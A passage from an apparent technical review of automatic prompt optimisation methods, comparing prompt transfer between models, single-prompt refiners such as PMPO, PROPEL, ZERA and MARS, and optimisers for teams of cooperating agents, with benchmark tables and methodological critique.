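| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 58.0 | 56.8 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 61.2 | 77.2 | 70.0 | 64.0 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.8 | 79.2 | 80.0 | 85.2 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2 | 94.8 | 89.6 | 96.0 | 95.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 97.2 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 97.2 | 98.0 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 19 points lower with the largest model's instruction than with its own, a difference far too large to be chance with about 200 test questions. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 6 points higher with the largest model's instruction, which suggests that its main weakness was writing instructions rather than following them. The 0.5-billion-parameter model scored close to random guessing with all five instructions.

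An 8-billion-parameter model can still do very badly with a large model's prompt. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) reports that Qwen3 8B's own optimised prompt raised its grammar correction score from 50.74 to 52.28. A prompt optimised for Gemini lowered the score to 23.64, because Qwen missed most of the errors. Part of this drop may be due to the number of sentences Qwen corrected at a time, which was 5 with its own prompt and 15 with Gemini's.

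Prompts often transfer better from weaker models to stronger ones. In the chess study, the prompt optimised for Jev, the second-weakest target, improved all seven other models. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.6% with it, compared with 16.3% with the best prompt optimised for DeepSeek itself. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from its own prompt, but that prompt made five of the other seven models worse. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), a prompt for Gemini's Flash model raised the larger Pro model's score from 72.5% to 80% on a bracket-closing task. Flash scored 91% with the same prompt.

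On average, though, a prompt borrowed from another model doesn't help. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested prompts from each of 11 models on the others, using questions about whether one statement follows from another, and found an average change of −1.4%. *S2LPP* (Cheng, Li and colleagues) found that the same prompts tend to work best on models of different sizes, and used a small model to choose templates for a larger one. The two findings are compatible, because the same ordinary template can work best on several models even if they respond differently to a prompt that corrects one model's particular mistakes.

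*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports that instructions about meaning transfer reliably between models, while rules about output format often need changes. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) automates these changes. It optimises prompts for two models on a few sample tasks, learns from the resulting pairs how the models' prompts differ, and then converts one model's prompts for new tasks into prompts for the other. The paper reports consistent improvements.

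### Giving the search a clearer signal

PMPO, Zhao and colleagues' method, tackles noise by changing the score. It measures how probable the target finds the reference answer y, given the question x and the instruction p:

L = −Σ log P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, x, p)

The cross-entropy loss is the negative log probability of the correct answer, summed over its tokens, so lower is better. Suppose a new instruction raises the probability of a correct one-token answer from 0.2 to 0.4, but a wrong answer still has probability 0.5. Accuracy at temperature 0 remains zero, but the loss falls from 1.61 to 0.92. Computing the loss takes one pass through the target model, without generating any text.

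PMPO also uses the loss to find weak parts of an instruction. The model marks up to five separable parts, and the program hides each in turn. A part is harmful if hiding it lowers the loss. For each of the three hardest examples, the model receives this analysis with the example and writes four new versions of the instruction. The program keeps the version with the lowest loss and repeats the process up to 20 times. Small models get a shorter, simpler meta-prompt.

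With Qwen2.5 14B, PMPO averaged 80.6% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 78.0% for EvoPrompt, 77.0% for OPRO and 75.2% for "Let's think step by step". On GSM8K it scored 94.0% and OPRO 93.6%, a difference of about five questions. Removing the masking analysis lowered the BIG-Bench Hard average by 1.6 points. But Zhao and colleagues didn't run the same search with accuracy in place of the loss, so it is unknown how much using the loss, a finer score, helps. Zhou and colleagues had earlier tried a similar score in APE and found that accuracy predicted test performance better. PMPO also needs token probabilities, which most closed models don't provide.

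In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep accuracy as the score and change the questions. They split the variation in measured scores into real differences between prompts (q² in the illustration above) and randomness in the target's answers. The random part shrinks with more answers. But q² also shrinks with more questions, because a prompt that helps on one question may hurt on another, and the effects cancel out in the average.

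This was a serious problem on AIME, where the randomness was larger than the real differences between prompts. The p1 method therefore estimates q² for every pair of training questions and keeps the pair with the highest value. It then uses reinforcement learning to train the optimiser to write high-scoring prompts, so the optimiser does not need to read any trajectories. The target and the optimiser were separate copies of Qwen3 4B. The table gives accuracy in per cent on four sets of competition problems.

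| Training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 | HMMT 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 54.4 | 40.7 | 27.9 |
| GEPA | 46.9 | 54.2 | 40.6 | 27.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, all 30 questions | 47.2 | 54.6 | 40.3 | 27.0 |
| p1, one pair | 54.0 | 62.2 | 45.4 | 29.4 |
| p1, another pair | 50.1 | 57.2 | 42.3 | 28.3 |

This is the clearest evidence that noise can be the main obstacle. Both models, the training method and the approximate number of answers per prompt stayed the same, and the gains appeared only when the questions changed. The choice of questions isn't enough by itself, though, because GEPA didn't improve when it received the better pair for training or validation. Gao and colleagues note that GEPA's prompt contained advice for particular geometry problems.

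p1 has its own limits. With a 1.7-billion-parameter target, the better pair added only 1 to 2 points on three of the sets and lowered the fourth. Finding a pair is also expensive. Gao and colleagues' analysis used 16 prompts, 30 questions and 128 answers to each combination, or 61,440 answers before any optimisation. On IFBench, where a good prompt tends to help with most questions, filtering was harmful. All 64 training questions raised Qwen3 4B from 35.0% to 39.5%, while the best 16 raised it only to 37.4%.

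## Expert principles and past records in multi-agent refinement

Putting more help in the meta-prompt is easier than training the optimiser model, as p1 does. Several systems give the optimiser rules of prompt design, a record of earlier attempts with written feedback, or both, and split the work among several model roles. All the roles refine one prompt, so the task differs from tuning a separate prompt for each of several cooperating agents. Most of these systems combine rules, records and roles, and some also use a stronger model, so their overall scores don't show which addition helped.

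### How PROPEL refines a prompt

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues designed PROPEL for target models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the standard version, GPT-4 is both judge and optimiser. Each round has five steps:

1. The target answers ten training examples with the current prompt.
2. The judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 and suggests how the prompt may have caused its faults.
3. A further model call averages the ten scores and summarises the complaints that recur.
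4. The program adds the prompt, the summary and the average score to a record, which PROPEL calls the state.
5. The optimiser reads the record and a list of design rules, then writes one new prompt.

In the published sample run, Llama 3.2 1B had to describe a call-centre agent's strengths in at most five points. It kept writing too many, ten in one case. The judge's summary included an average score of 2.3 and listed the excess points as the recurring fault. GPT-4 then wrote a new prompt that asked for up to five positive actions and listed five areas to look at.

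The search stops after ten rounds, or earlier if the average score reaches 4.5. The record has room for ten entries, so it covers the whole run. PROPEL returns the latest prompt even if an earlier one scored higher, so a bad rewrite in the last round can ruin the result. OPRO returns the best prompt it has found.

### Rules fitted to the target model

PROPEL's expert priors start as a list of 50 principles taken from earlier research and model documentation. Some are familiar techniques, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or giving examples. Others concern style, such as adding "please", using the past tense or threatening the model with a penalty.

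To find out which principles suit a target, GPT-4 rewrites the starting prompt to follow each one. The target then answers ten examples with each rewritten prompt, and the judge scores the answers. PROPEL converts the scores to percentages by dividing by 5, so the lowest possible score is 20%. Principles that average above 70% become rules to emphasise, and those below 50% become rules to avoid. If all of the principles pass 70%, or none do, PROPEL instead uses

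z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is a principle's average score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation across all the principles. It emphasises those with z above 1 and avoids those with z below −1.

For summarisation, the rules for Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B are nearly the same. With both models, the optimiser should use direct requests, plain language and worked examples, and avoid one-sentence prompts, technical language and offering a tip. However, it should use politeness and avoid threatening a penalty with the 1B model, and do the reverse with the 3B model. These differences may be real, but they could also be noise. If the grades of single answers vary by about one point out of five, the average of ten has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and a few of the 50 principles would probably be misclassified as ones to use or avoid.

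Sorting the principles takes at least 500 answers from the target for each task, while one run of the loop uses at most 100. Sorting also amounts to a prompt search, since each of the 50 rewritten prompts is a candidate. The best of them might already be a large improvement on the starting prompt, as in APE, but Mayilvaghanan and colleagues don't report how well it did.

### Results on call-centre conversations

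The largest gains come from private data at Observe.AI, where all three authors work. The target model summarised transcripts of calls between customers and agents. Each search used ten conversations, and the test used another 100. GPT-4o graded the test summaries from 1 to 5. The table gives the change in the average grade, converted to a percentage, over five starting prompts. GrIPS, one of the baselines, makes small edits such as deleting, swapping or paraphrasing phrases.

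| Target model | GrIPS | ProTeGi | OPRO | PROPEL, target in all roles | PROPEL with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +3.28 | −3.20 | −2.00 | −14.00 | +22.67 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +2.79 | +2.67 | +8.00 | −12.34 | +14.17 |
| Flan-T5 3B | +5.60 | +1.58 | +6.56 | −8.38 | +10.29 |
| Mistral 7B | +5.96 | −13.00 | +10.05 | +17.39 | +21.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | −2.32 | −7.46 | +5.00 | +21.35 | +23.68 |

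A change of 20 is one full grade out of five, so PROPEL with GPT-4 raised Llama 3.2 1B's score by slightly more than one grade.

OPRO's −2.00 result doesn't show whether small models can optimise prompts, because the appendix lists GPT-4 as OPRO's optimiser and evaluator. OPRO also wrote only one prompt per step for ten steps, compared with up to 1,600 prompts in Yang and colleagues' experiments. The comparison does show that GPT-4, with about ten attempts, did better when it had PROPEL's rules, written feedback and record than when it had OPRO's scores. However, the comparison favours PROPEL, because OPRO had no equivalent of the 500 answers used to prepare the rules.

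The grader is another weakness. GPT-4o marked the test answers on the same four criteria that the GPT-4 judge had used during the search, so part of the gain may come from PROPEL fitting its prompts to that kind of grader. This is less likely to explain the whole gain, because PROPEL with GPT-4 also improved results on entity extraction, where the target model had to pull out details such as names from a call. On that task, it raised ROUGE-1, which counts the words an answer shares with the reference, by 4.6 to 16.4 points for the five models.

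On QMSum, a public set of meeting transcripts, the same system improved all five targets by an average of 8.4 points, less than half the 18.5-point average on the private summaries. The tests used only two starting prompts on QMSum and five on the private summaries. The paper gives no error bars, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

### Small models in every role

The version with one model in all three roles does test self-optimisation. Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Flan-T5 3B ended with worse prompts on all four tasks: the two summarisation sets, entity extraction and MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B improved on all four. The largest fall was 48 points, for Llama 3.2 1B on entity extraction. Since no answer can score below 20%, the model must have averaged at least 68% on that task with the original prompts.

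On the private summaries, Llama 3 8B gained almost as much on its own as it did with GPT-4. The gap was larger on QMSum, where the model gained 5.7 points on its own and 12.2 with GPT-4. Even on its own, it may have had some help from GPT-4, which had rewritten the prompts used to sort the principles.

These results suggest that the models of this period became able to run such a loop somewhere between 3 and 7 billion parameters. They don't show which role the smallest models failed in, because the judge and the optimiser changed together. A test with GPT-4 as judge and Llama 3.2 1B as optimiser would have helped to tell the two roles' effects apart.

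One published prompt, though, shows Llama 3.2 1B failing as an optimiser. It received the same directions as GPT-4 to output only the new prompt, but it announced an optimised version and then listed three tasks. One was the original task with "summarize" changed to "critique". Another asked for a comprehensive customer service strategy, which was unrelated to the original task, and the third asked the target to check that strategy.

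Such mistakes do more harm in PROPEL because it tests only one proposal per round, doesn't compare the result with the original prompt before accepting it, and returns whatever prompt it has at the end. It also uses a model to average ten scores, which ordinary code would do without error. A program that extracted the prompt, calculated the average and kept the best version could have avoided some of the losses. Zhou and Cheng improved Llama 3.1 8B with a similar approach, using a pool of 100 prompts tested with little compute, but nobody has tried these changes on PROPEL's 1-billion-parameter target model.

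### What the rules add

The ablations used the five private summarisation prompts, with GPT-4 as judge and optimiser throughout. The table gives the change in the grade.

| What the optimiser received | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | +22.67 | +14.17 |
| No rules | +1.67 | +5.14 |
| Randomly chosen rules | +7.62 | +4.86 |
| Reversed rules | −6.74 | −7.84 |
| Only the latest entry in the record | +13.80 | +10.13 |
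| Scores without written feedback | +8.20 | +6.21 |
| Written feedback without scores | +7.30 | +5.83 |

Without the rules, PROPEL barely improved the 1B model's summaries, even though GPT-4 still had the scores, the criticism and the full record. It gained 5.14 points on the 3B model, less than OPRO's 8.00. On this task, a strong optimiser with detailed feedback was therefore not enough without the rules.

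Mayilvaghanan and colleagues made the random rules by drawing seven principles to emphasise and seven to avoid from the same list of 50. These rules raised the 1B model's score by about 6 points and made no real difference to the 3B model's. So most of the benefit seems to come from testing the principles on the target model, and less from the expert advice itself.

The reversed rules were to emphasise what had worked badly and avoid what had worked well. Results were 29 and 22 points lower than with the correct rules, too large a drop to be explained by small differences between runs. However, the reversed rules were bad advice for almost any model. Those given to GPT-4 were to remove task details and shorten the prompt to one sentence. Giving Llama 3.2 1B the rules for another model would better test whether rules need to fit the target model, but the paper includes no such test.

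GPT-4 also followed the rules only loosely. Its final prompt for the 1B model warns of penalties for ignoring the instructions, which was against the rules. The prompt also refers to a "hypothetical interaction", although the model had a real transcript to summarise.

A separate experiment shows how much the starting prompt matters. GPT-4 used the rules to write an easy and a hard version of each prompt. The 1B model scored 67.6% with the easy versions and 40.1% with the hard ones. PROPEL raised these scores to 81.1% and 73.5%, a much larger gain for the hard versions.

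### Principles for judging answers

*ZERA* (Yi, Khang and Park, 2025) uses principles to judge the target model's answers, whereas PROPEL uses them to write prompts. ZERA's eight principles are completeness, conciseness, correctness, expression style, faithfulness, meaning accuracy, reasoning quality and structural alignment (matching the expected layout).

For each answer, a judge model gives each principle k a weight αₖ from 0 to 1 and a score sₖ from 1 to 10. The total is

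u = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + α₈s₈

Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and conciseness 0.2. An answer that scores 9 for correctness and 3 for conciseness gets 9.6 from these two criteria, and an answer that scores 5 for correctness and 9 for conciseness gets 6.8. With equal weights, the second answer would score higher. In practice, the judge gave reasoning a high weight for mathematics problems and gave conciseness a higher weight for summaries.

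The optimiser then rewrites the prompt and a description of the task. It receives the current prompt and the two before it, with their critiques, and the best prompt so far. It also receives the three answers with the highest totals and the two with the lowest. A round usually has about five examples, so these answers normally cover the whole round. The search starts with no information about the task and a prompt that contains only a greeting to the user.

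On GSM8K, ZERA raised Llama 3.1 70B from 34.1% to 92.7%, compared with 89.2% for OPRO. Nearly all of ZERA's gain comes from a bad baseline, in which the model was told to give the answer without any explanation. Meta reported 95.1% for the same model with eight worked examples. ZERA's lead over OPRO is a little under two standard errors on 500 questions, but ZERA used only 287 model calls and 0.9 million tokens, compared with 5,065 calls and 1.8 million tokens for OPRO.

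ZERA's clearest win was on SAMSum, a set of short chats to summarise. It scored 33.3 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference summary, while OPRO scored 27.3. ZERA's prompt asked for one sentence and included three examples with one-sentence summaries, whereas the baseline prompt asked for three to five sentences. Judging answers on layout and length probably helped ZERA here.

Mistral 7B, the only small target, gained an average of 7.6 points over nine benchmarks. More than half of the total gain came from GSM8K, where its score rose from 11.5% to 53.0%. Its score fell by 0.7 points on one benchmark and 3.4 on another.

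The ablations used GPT-3.5 as the target. The table gives accuracy in per cent on BIG-Bench Hard and on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects.

| Principles used | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 37.3 |
| Correctness and reasoning | 26.2 | 45.4 |
| The other six | 55.2 | 43.2 |
| All eight, equal weights | 42.6 | 41.1 |
| All eight, weights fitted to the task | 59.8 | 46.2 |

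The scores for "None" are identical to those of the unoptimised prompt in Yi and colleagues' main results. The table therefore compares ZERA with no optimisation, and doesn't show whether eight principles work better than ordinary criticism. Two of the reduced versions also scored lower on BIG-Bench Hard than the unoptimised prompt. When the judge scored only correctness and reasoning, it didn't score layout separately, so GPT-3.5 may have reasoned well but answered in a form the grader rejected.

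### A planner, a teacher and a critic

*MARS*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, divides the optimiser's job among four roles. A planner breaks the task of improving the prompt into a series of smaller goals. For each goal, a teacher asks a question about the prompt, a critic checks whether the question is clear and relevant, and a student rewrites the prompt in response. The teacher can revise a poor question once. The teacher, critic and student all see the earlier dialogue. After the last goal, the target answers questions with the new prompt. The process repeats up to ten times, stopping early if accuracy rises by less than one percentage point.

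The main model in the experiments was DeepSeek-V2.5, a large model. MARS averaged 85.1% over 12 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, compared with 79.1% for OPRO and 69.8% for a chain-of-thought prompt. On five tasks in Chinese, law and mathematics, MARS averaged 75.8%, compared with 67.8% for OPRO.

The ablations cover the six BIG-Bench Hard tasks. For comparison, the table includes OPRO's average on the same tasks.

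| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full MARS | 79.6 |
| Without the critic | 76.0 |
| Without the planner | 72.8 |
| OPRO | 72.7 |
| Without the teacher, critic and student | 68.3 |

Removing the dialogue caused the largest drop, but it also removed the only role that rewrites the prompt, so the planner's goals went straight to the target. MARS therefore needs something to turn goals into a prompt, though one model could perhaps have done that in a single call. Removing the critic was a more informative test because the rest of the system stayed in place. It lowered the score by 3.6 points, but the full system also made more model calls.

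A more serious problem with the evaluation is that the published procedure measures accuracy on the test set after each round and uses it to decide whether to stop. The final test scores are therefore not an independent check on the prompts, and the amount of bias is hard to estimate.

### Records of earlier attempts

Showing GPT-4 PROPEL's full record, rather than only the latest entry, raised scores by 8.9 points for Llama 3.2 1B and 4.0 points for the 3B model. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the most useful kind of history added only 1 to 3 points. PROPEL may depend more on its record because the program doesn't keep the best prompt, so if a rewrite goes wrong, the optimiser can only return to an earlier version by finding it in the record. Keeping the best prompt automatically might produce much of the same benefit.

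The contents of the record seem to matter more than its length. With one entry containing both a score and written feedback, PROPEL gained 13.80 points for the 1B model. With up to ten entries, it gained 8.20 points when they had only scores and 7.30 when they had only written feedback. The two kinds of feedback may well work best together, but a jump from around 8 points to 22.67 is surprisingly large, and some of it may be luck because there were only five prompts.

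*The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) suggests the record can be simple. Its optimiser keeps notes on what worked, what didn't and what to try next. On AIME and HotpotQA, these notes did about as well as more detailed ones written for the task, and sometimes about 1% better. Detailed instructions could make the notes rigid or noisy.

Records can also come from other people's prompts. *MA-SAPO* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started with HelpSteer2, a public set of about 20,000 prompts and answers that people had rated. For each pair, OpenAI's o4-mini explained the ratings, diagnosed the weaknesses and listed possible edits. When a new prompt arrives, MA-SAPO looks up the three old prompts with the most similar wording. One model role compares the new prompt with their records, and another rewrites it. MA-SAPO doesn't search through candidate prompts, and each user's prompt gets its own rewrite,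 as in MePO.

A reward model, trained to predict human ratings, scored the answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Seo and colleagues average all five, so a longer and more complicated answer scores higher. The table below gives their average, multiplied by 100, with the average of helpfulness, correctness and coherence alone in brackets. In "plain retrieval", the model is given ten similar prompts and answers without o4-mini's diagnoses.

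| Model and test set | Plain retrieval | MARS | MA-SAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HelpSteer1 | 47.8 (53.4) | 51.0 (56.7) | 64.9 (66.9) |
| GPT-4o, HelpSteer2 | 60.0 (64.3) | 57.9 (62.1) | 64.9 (65.5) |
| Llama 3 8B, HelpSteer1 | 42.7 (46.6) | 51.1 (54.1) | 60.9 (57.7) |
| Llama 3 8B, HelpSteer2 | 52.5 (55.6) | 54.8 (57.7) | 60.7 (56.8) |

MA-SAPO has the highest published average in every comparison. On the three narrower criteria, its lead is large only with GPT-4o on HelpSteer1, and it falls slightly behind MARS with Llama 3 8B on HelpSteer2. Much of Llama 3 8B's apparent improvement was in verbosity, where it scored 84 on both test sets.

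Changing the number of records from one to two, three or four moved the five-part average by no more than 1 point in all four settings. Seo and colleagues didn't test the same two roles with no records, so the value of the records is unclear. They also didn't have Llama 3 8B write its own diagnoses. It worked from a stronger model's explanations, which neither MARS nor plain retrieval had.

Merging the two rewriting roles into one lowered the five-part average in every setting, by 0.6 to 7.3 points. But the single role did better on helpfulness, correctness and coherence in two settings, and about equally well in a third. The separate roles seem mainly to have made answers longer and more complex.

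MA-SAPO uses about 5,000 input tokens per prompt, compared with more than 17,000 for MARS. The MA-SAPO figure excludes preparation, which takes three calls to o4-mini for each of the 20,300 training pairs, or about 61,000 calls in total.

### One agent in place of several

ReAPO uses a single agent, and its results suggest that extra roles are not the main source of the gains. With GPT-4.1 mini as both optimiser and target, Dumitrescu and colleagues found no clear difference between ReAPO and GEPA on five of six public benchmarks, but GEPA was better on PUPA, the privacy task. Optimisation cost $17.40 in total with ReAPO and $64.50 with GEPA.

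A small model can also improve a prompt without specialist agents. With Qwen3.5 9B in both roles, ReAPO and GEPA were within about a point of each other on HoVer and LiveBench-Math. GEPA led by 2.6 points on HotpotQA, and ReAPO led by 11.3 on AIME, where GEPA's prompt scored slightly below the original. GEPA is not a multi-role system like MARS, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about specialist roles.

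Guidance on how to optimise mattered more. ReAPO's standard directions tell the agent to group errors by cause, trace each error to the responsible prompt and allow for noise in the scores. Dumitrescu and colleagues removed most of this advice and cut the number of bad answers the agent studied from 15 to five. With GPT-5 as the optimiser, scores fell by 2.8 to 7.4 points on four of five benchmarks. On HotpotQA and HoVer, the agent with the shorter directions did worse than one that saw only the overall scores. Because the experiment changed both the advice and the number of examples, it doesn't show which change had the larger effect.

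Even GPT-5 benefited from these directions, so expert guidance can help strong optimisers as well as weak ones. PROPEL also supports this, since GPT-4 achieved little for the 1B model without its rules. But a strong optimiser mattered too. With the rules in place, replacing Llama 3.2 1B with GPT-4 as judge and optimiser changed the result on the private summaries from −14.00 to +22.67. For Llama 3 8B, the same replacement added only 2.3 points.

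Guidance can also fail if the optimiser follows it too literally. When Dumitrescu and colleagues removed ReAPO's tools for inspecting answers but still mentioned them in the directions, GPT-4.1 mini kept trying indefinitely to call the missing tools. It could continue only after they deleted those mentions.

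## Optimising the prompts of several cooperating agents

PROPEL and ZERA use several model roles to refine a single prompt. In a multi-agent system, several agents do the task itself, each with its own prompt. An agent here is a language model with a role and often tools, such as web search. The optimiser has to decide which prompts to change as well as how to change them.

### Whose prompt to change

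Suppose three agents have to work out how many years passed between the openings of the Sydney Harbour Bridge and the Golden Gate Bridge. A researcher looks up the dates, a calculator subtracts one from the other, and a writer gives the answer. The bridges opened in 1932 and 1937, but the researcher reports 1933 for the Golden Gate, the year construction began. The calculator correctly subtracts 1932 from 1933, the writer answers "1", and the team scores zero.

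When several agents work on a task together, the score of the final result doesn't show which agent's prompt to change. For example, a researcher agent might make a mistake that a calculator agent might have caught if its prompt had told it to check its inputs. Working out how much each agent contributed to a result is called credit assignment.

Optimising prompts is harder when two agents fail at once. Suppose the researcher's prompt needs correcting, and the writer also answers in a full sentence when the grader accepts only a number. Correcting either prompt alone leaves the score at zero, so a search that changes one prompt at a time and keeps only changes that raise the score would reject both corrections. Testing combinations of prompts avoids this, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents. With ten candidate prompts per agent, three agents have 1,000 combinations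 and five have 100,000.

### How much optimisation helps a team

The broadest test so far is *MAS-PromptBench* (June 2026), which extends two existing optimisers, GEPA and MIPRO, to teams of agents. The GEPA version treats each agent as a module, so it still changes one prompt at a time, using that agent's trace, the surrounding messages and the team's result. The MIPRO version writes three instructions and three sets of worked examples for each agent, then searches for a good combination across the team in only three trials.

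Both versions use 25 training and 25 validation examples and keep the original prompts unless the new ones score higher in validation. The agents are copies of Qwen3.5 9B with reasoning mode switched off, while a 122-billion-parameter model writes GEPA's revisions.

The nine tasks cover reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. The table gives GEPA's average scores across all nine, using teams of four agents.

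| Arrangement | Before | After | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 49.9 | 54.1 | +14.0 | −3.3 |
| Independent: agents work separately, then vote | 58.3 | 57.8 | +6.0 | −16.0 |
| Sequential: each agent passes its output to the next | 58.4 | 58.9 | +9.0 | −6.6 |
| Centralised: a coordinator gives out subtasks | 56.2 | 57.8 | +14.0 | −9.0 |
| Decentralised: all agents exchange messages, then vote or test their code | 59.0 | 61.3 | +12.0 | none |

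Teams gained an average of 1.0 point, compared with 4.2 for a single agent. Of the 36 combinations of task and team, 16 improved, 8 got worse and 12 stayed exactly the same, probably because the program often kept the original prompts. Teams gained about 2 points on tool use and 1.4 on coding, but lost 0.8 on reasoning. The paper's explanation is that a prompt can directly control things like the format of a function call, while an improvement in one agent's reasoning can get lost before the final answer.

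The largest loss and the largest gain both need careful interpretation. The largest loss was on MATH, where independent agents fell from 76% to 60%. Without that result, the independent teams would have gained 1.5 points on average. The largest gain in the study, 24 points, came from a separate comparison of popular agent frameworks, in which a sequential team built with CrewAI rose from 60% to 84% on BFCL, a test of function calls. The sequential team in the table started at 84% on the same test and fell to 80%, so the 24-point gain only brought a poor starting system up to the level of another unoptimised one. Scores on this test move in steps of 4 points, which suggests 25 test questions, so the gain may be just six more correct answers.

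Larger teams gained less. On HotpotQA and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the average change was +2.4 points with two agents, +0.6 with four, −0.9 with eight and −2.1 with ten. Much of this decline comes from centralised teams on HotpotQA. Without them, the averages are +2.0, +2.0, +0.3 and −0.7, so the trend is weaker but still there.

Making agents fill in fixed fields, rather than write to each other freely, raised GEPA's average gain from 1.6 points to 4.3 but did not raise its final score. The fixed fields had lowered the starting score from 21.1% to 17.9%, and the larger gain only made up for that loss. GEPA finished at 22.1% with fixed fields and 22.8% with free messages. MIPRO did finish higher with fixed fields, at 24.1% compared with 21.3%.

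An optimiser can blur the division of labour between agents, as the published prompts for one centralised software-repair team show. The manager's original prompt included instructions for delegating work, and the original prompt for one worker, the navigator, prohibited editing files. After optimisation, the manager's prompt no longer lists the tools for delegating, and the navigator's prompt lists tools for editing files and running commands. The team's score still rose from 30.0% to 33.3%, but that is probably one more repair out of 30.

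### Judging an agent by what happens next

MASPO tries to give each agent credit for its effect on the others. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MASPO*, compare a new prompt with the old one on ten questions. For each question, a judge model answers three things: whether the agent's own output got better, whether the next agent's output got better, and whether the final answer got better. The score for the new prompt is

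0.4 × own + 0.4 × next + 0.2 × final

where each term is the share of questions on which the new prompt won. If it wins on 8 of 10 for the agent's own output, 5 for the next agent's and 4 for the final answer, it scores 0.32 + 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.60.

MASPO also stores cases in which an agent's own output improved but the next output or the final answer did not. In the bridge example, the researcher might write a fuller report with more dates, and the calculator might pick the wrong one. The optimiser receives up to three such cases when it writes new prompts. It works on each agent for three steps before moving on to the next, and goes through the whole team three times. When it returns to an agent, the program rescores that agent's saved prompts, because changes to earlier agents may have made the old scores wrong.

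The agents were copies of Qwen3 8B, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as optimiser and judge. Over six benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding, optimising the prompts raised the score of a chain of four agents from 65.3% to 70.4%. The score of a team with a layer of specialists and an agent that combined their answers rose from 68.3% to 71.1%. Before optimisation, the chain scored the same as a single agent with a plain prompt.

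When the judge assessed only the agent's own output, the chain's average fell to 67.8%, with lower scores on all six benchmarks. This is good evidence that assessing the effect on later agents matters. MASPO needs no answer key, but its judge was far stronger than the agents. A team of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents scored 84.9% on the same benchmarks before optimisation, so the judge could often have recognised a correct answer by solving the problem itself.

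Without further changes, the optimised prompts also raised the average scores of teams built from other models (DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4.6, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) by 2 to 4 points.

### Separating teamwork from each agent's own job

*CEPO* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead gives every agent a shared prompt about working together, followed by its own prompt about its job. An existing optimiser first improves the shared prompt using traces of the whole team. It then improves an individual agent's prompt using only what that agent received and wrote.

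In the bridge example, the calculator received 1932 and 1933 and subtracted them correctly, so its record contains nothing to fix. The researcher's record would show the mistake if its sources contained the right date. A rule that all agents should flag doubtful facts would go in the shared prompt. Giving the optimiser less information in this way prevents it from attributing an error to an agent that could not have detected it.

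The main tests used a team of five Qwen3.5 4B agents that answer questions about long documents, with GPT-5.4 as the optimiser. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent over five benchmarks. PE2 is an optimiser that examines errors and rewrites the prompt.

| Optimiser | On its own | With CEPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (original prompts) | 65.2 | – |
| OPRO | 65.3 | 67.1 |
| ProTeGi | 65.3 | 68.5 |
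| PE2 | 65.9 | 69.5 |

Without CEPO, the three optimisers barely improved the team's results, even when a strong model wrote the prompts. Adding CEPO improved the results for every optimiser on every benchmark.

Kim and colleagues looked more closely at MMLongBench-Doc, one of the five benchmarks. The original prompts scored 54.1%, PE2 reached 57.9%, and CEPO with PE2 reached 61.0%. Optimising only the shared prompt gave 58.6%. Doubling the number of PE2 rounds gave 57.4%, and letting PE2 write prompts as long as CEPO's gave 54.0%, so neither more rounds nor longer prompts explain CEPO's gain. Accuracy fell to 57.7% when they swapped the directions, so that the optimiser wrote about procedures in the shared prompt and about teamwork in the agent's own prompt.

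CEPO doesn't fully solve credit assignment, though, because the user has to choose which agents to optimise. The 61.0% came from changing the shared prompt and the prompt of only the agent that writes the first draft of the answer. Changing the final agent's prompt instead gave 55.8%, and changing all five gave 56.9%, both worse than leaving the agents' own prompts unchanged. These comparisons appear to use test scores, so choosing the best agent from them would inflate the 61.0% somewhat.

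Kim and colleagues also combined CEPO with MASPO, which raised the average on five mathematics and coding benchmarks from 72.9% to 73.9%. GPT-5 mini wrote and judged the prompts for the combination. The scores for MASPO alone are identical to those in Wang and colleagues' paper, where Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and judged the prompts, so the one-point difference is weak evidence of CEPO's effect.

### A ledger of past changes

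A record of earlier attempts could help with credit assignment over time by showing what effect each change to each agent had. *OptiMAS* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps such a record as a ledger of hypotheses. Each entry contains a suspected cause of failure, the evidence for it, the proposed change and the result expected if the hypothesis is right. In the bridge example, an entry might list confusion between construction dates and opening dates as the suspected cause, a change to the researcher's prompt to ask for both, and fewer wrong dates as the expected result.

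The optimiser checks the traces from later questions for the predicted effect, then marks the hypothesis as confirmed or refuted, or sets it aside. A higher score alone doesn't confirm a hypothesis. The optimiser reverses changes that did harm, and every change has to refer to an entry in the ledger.

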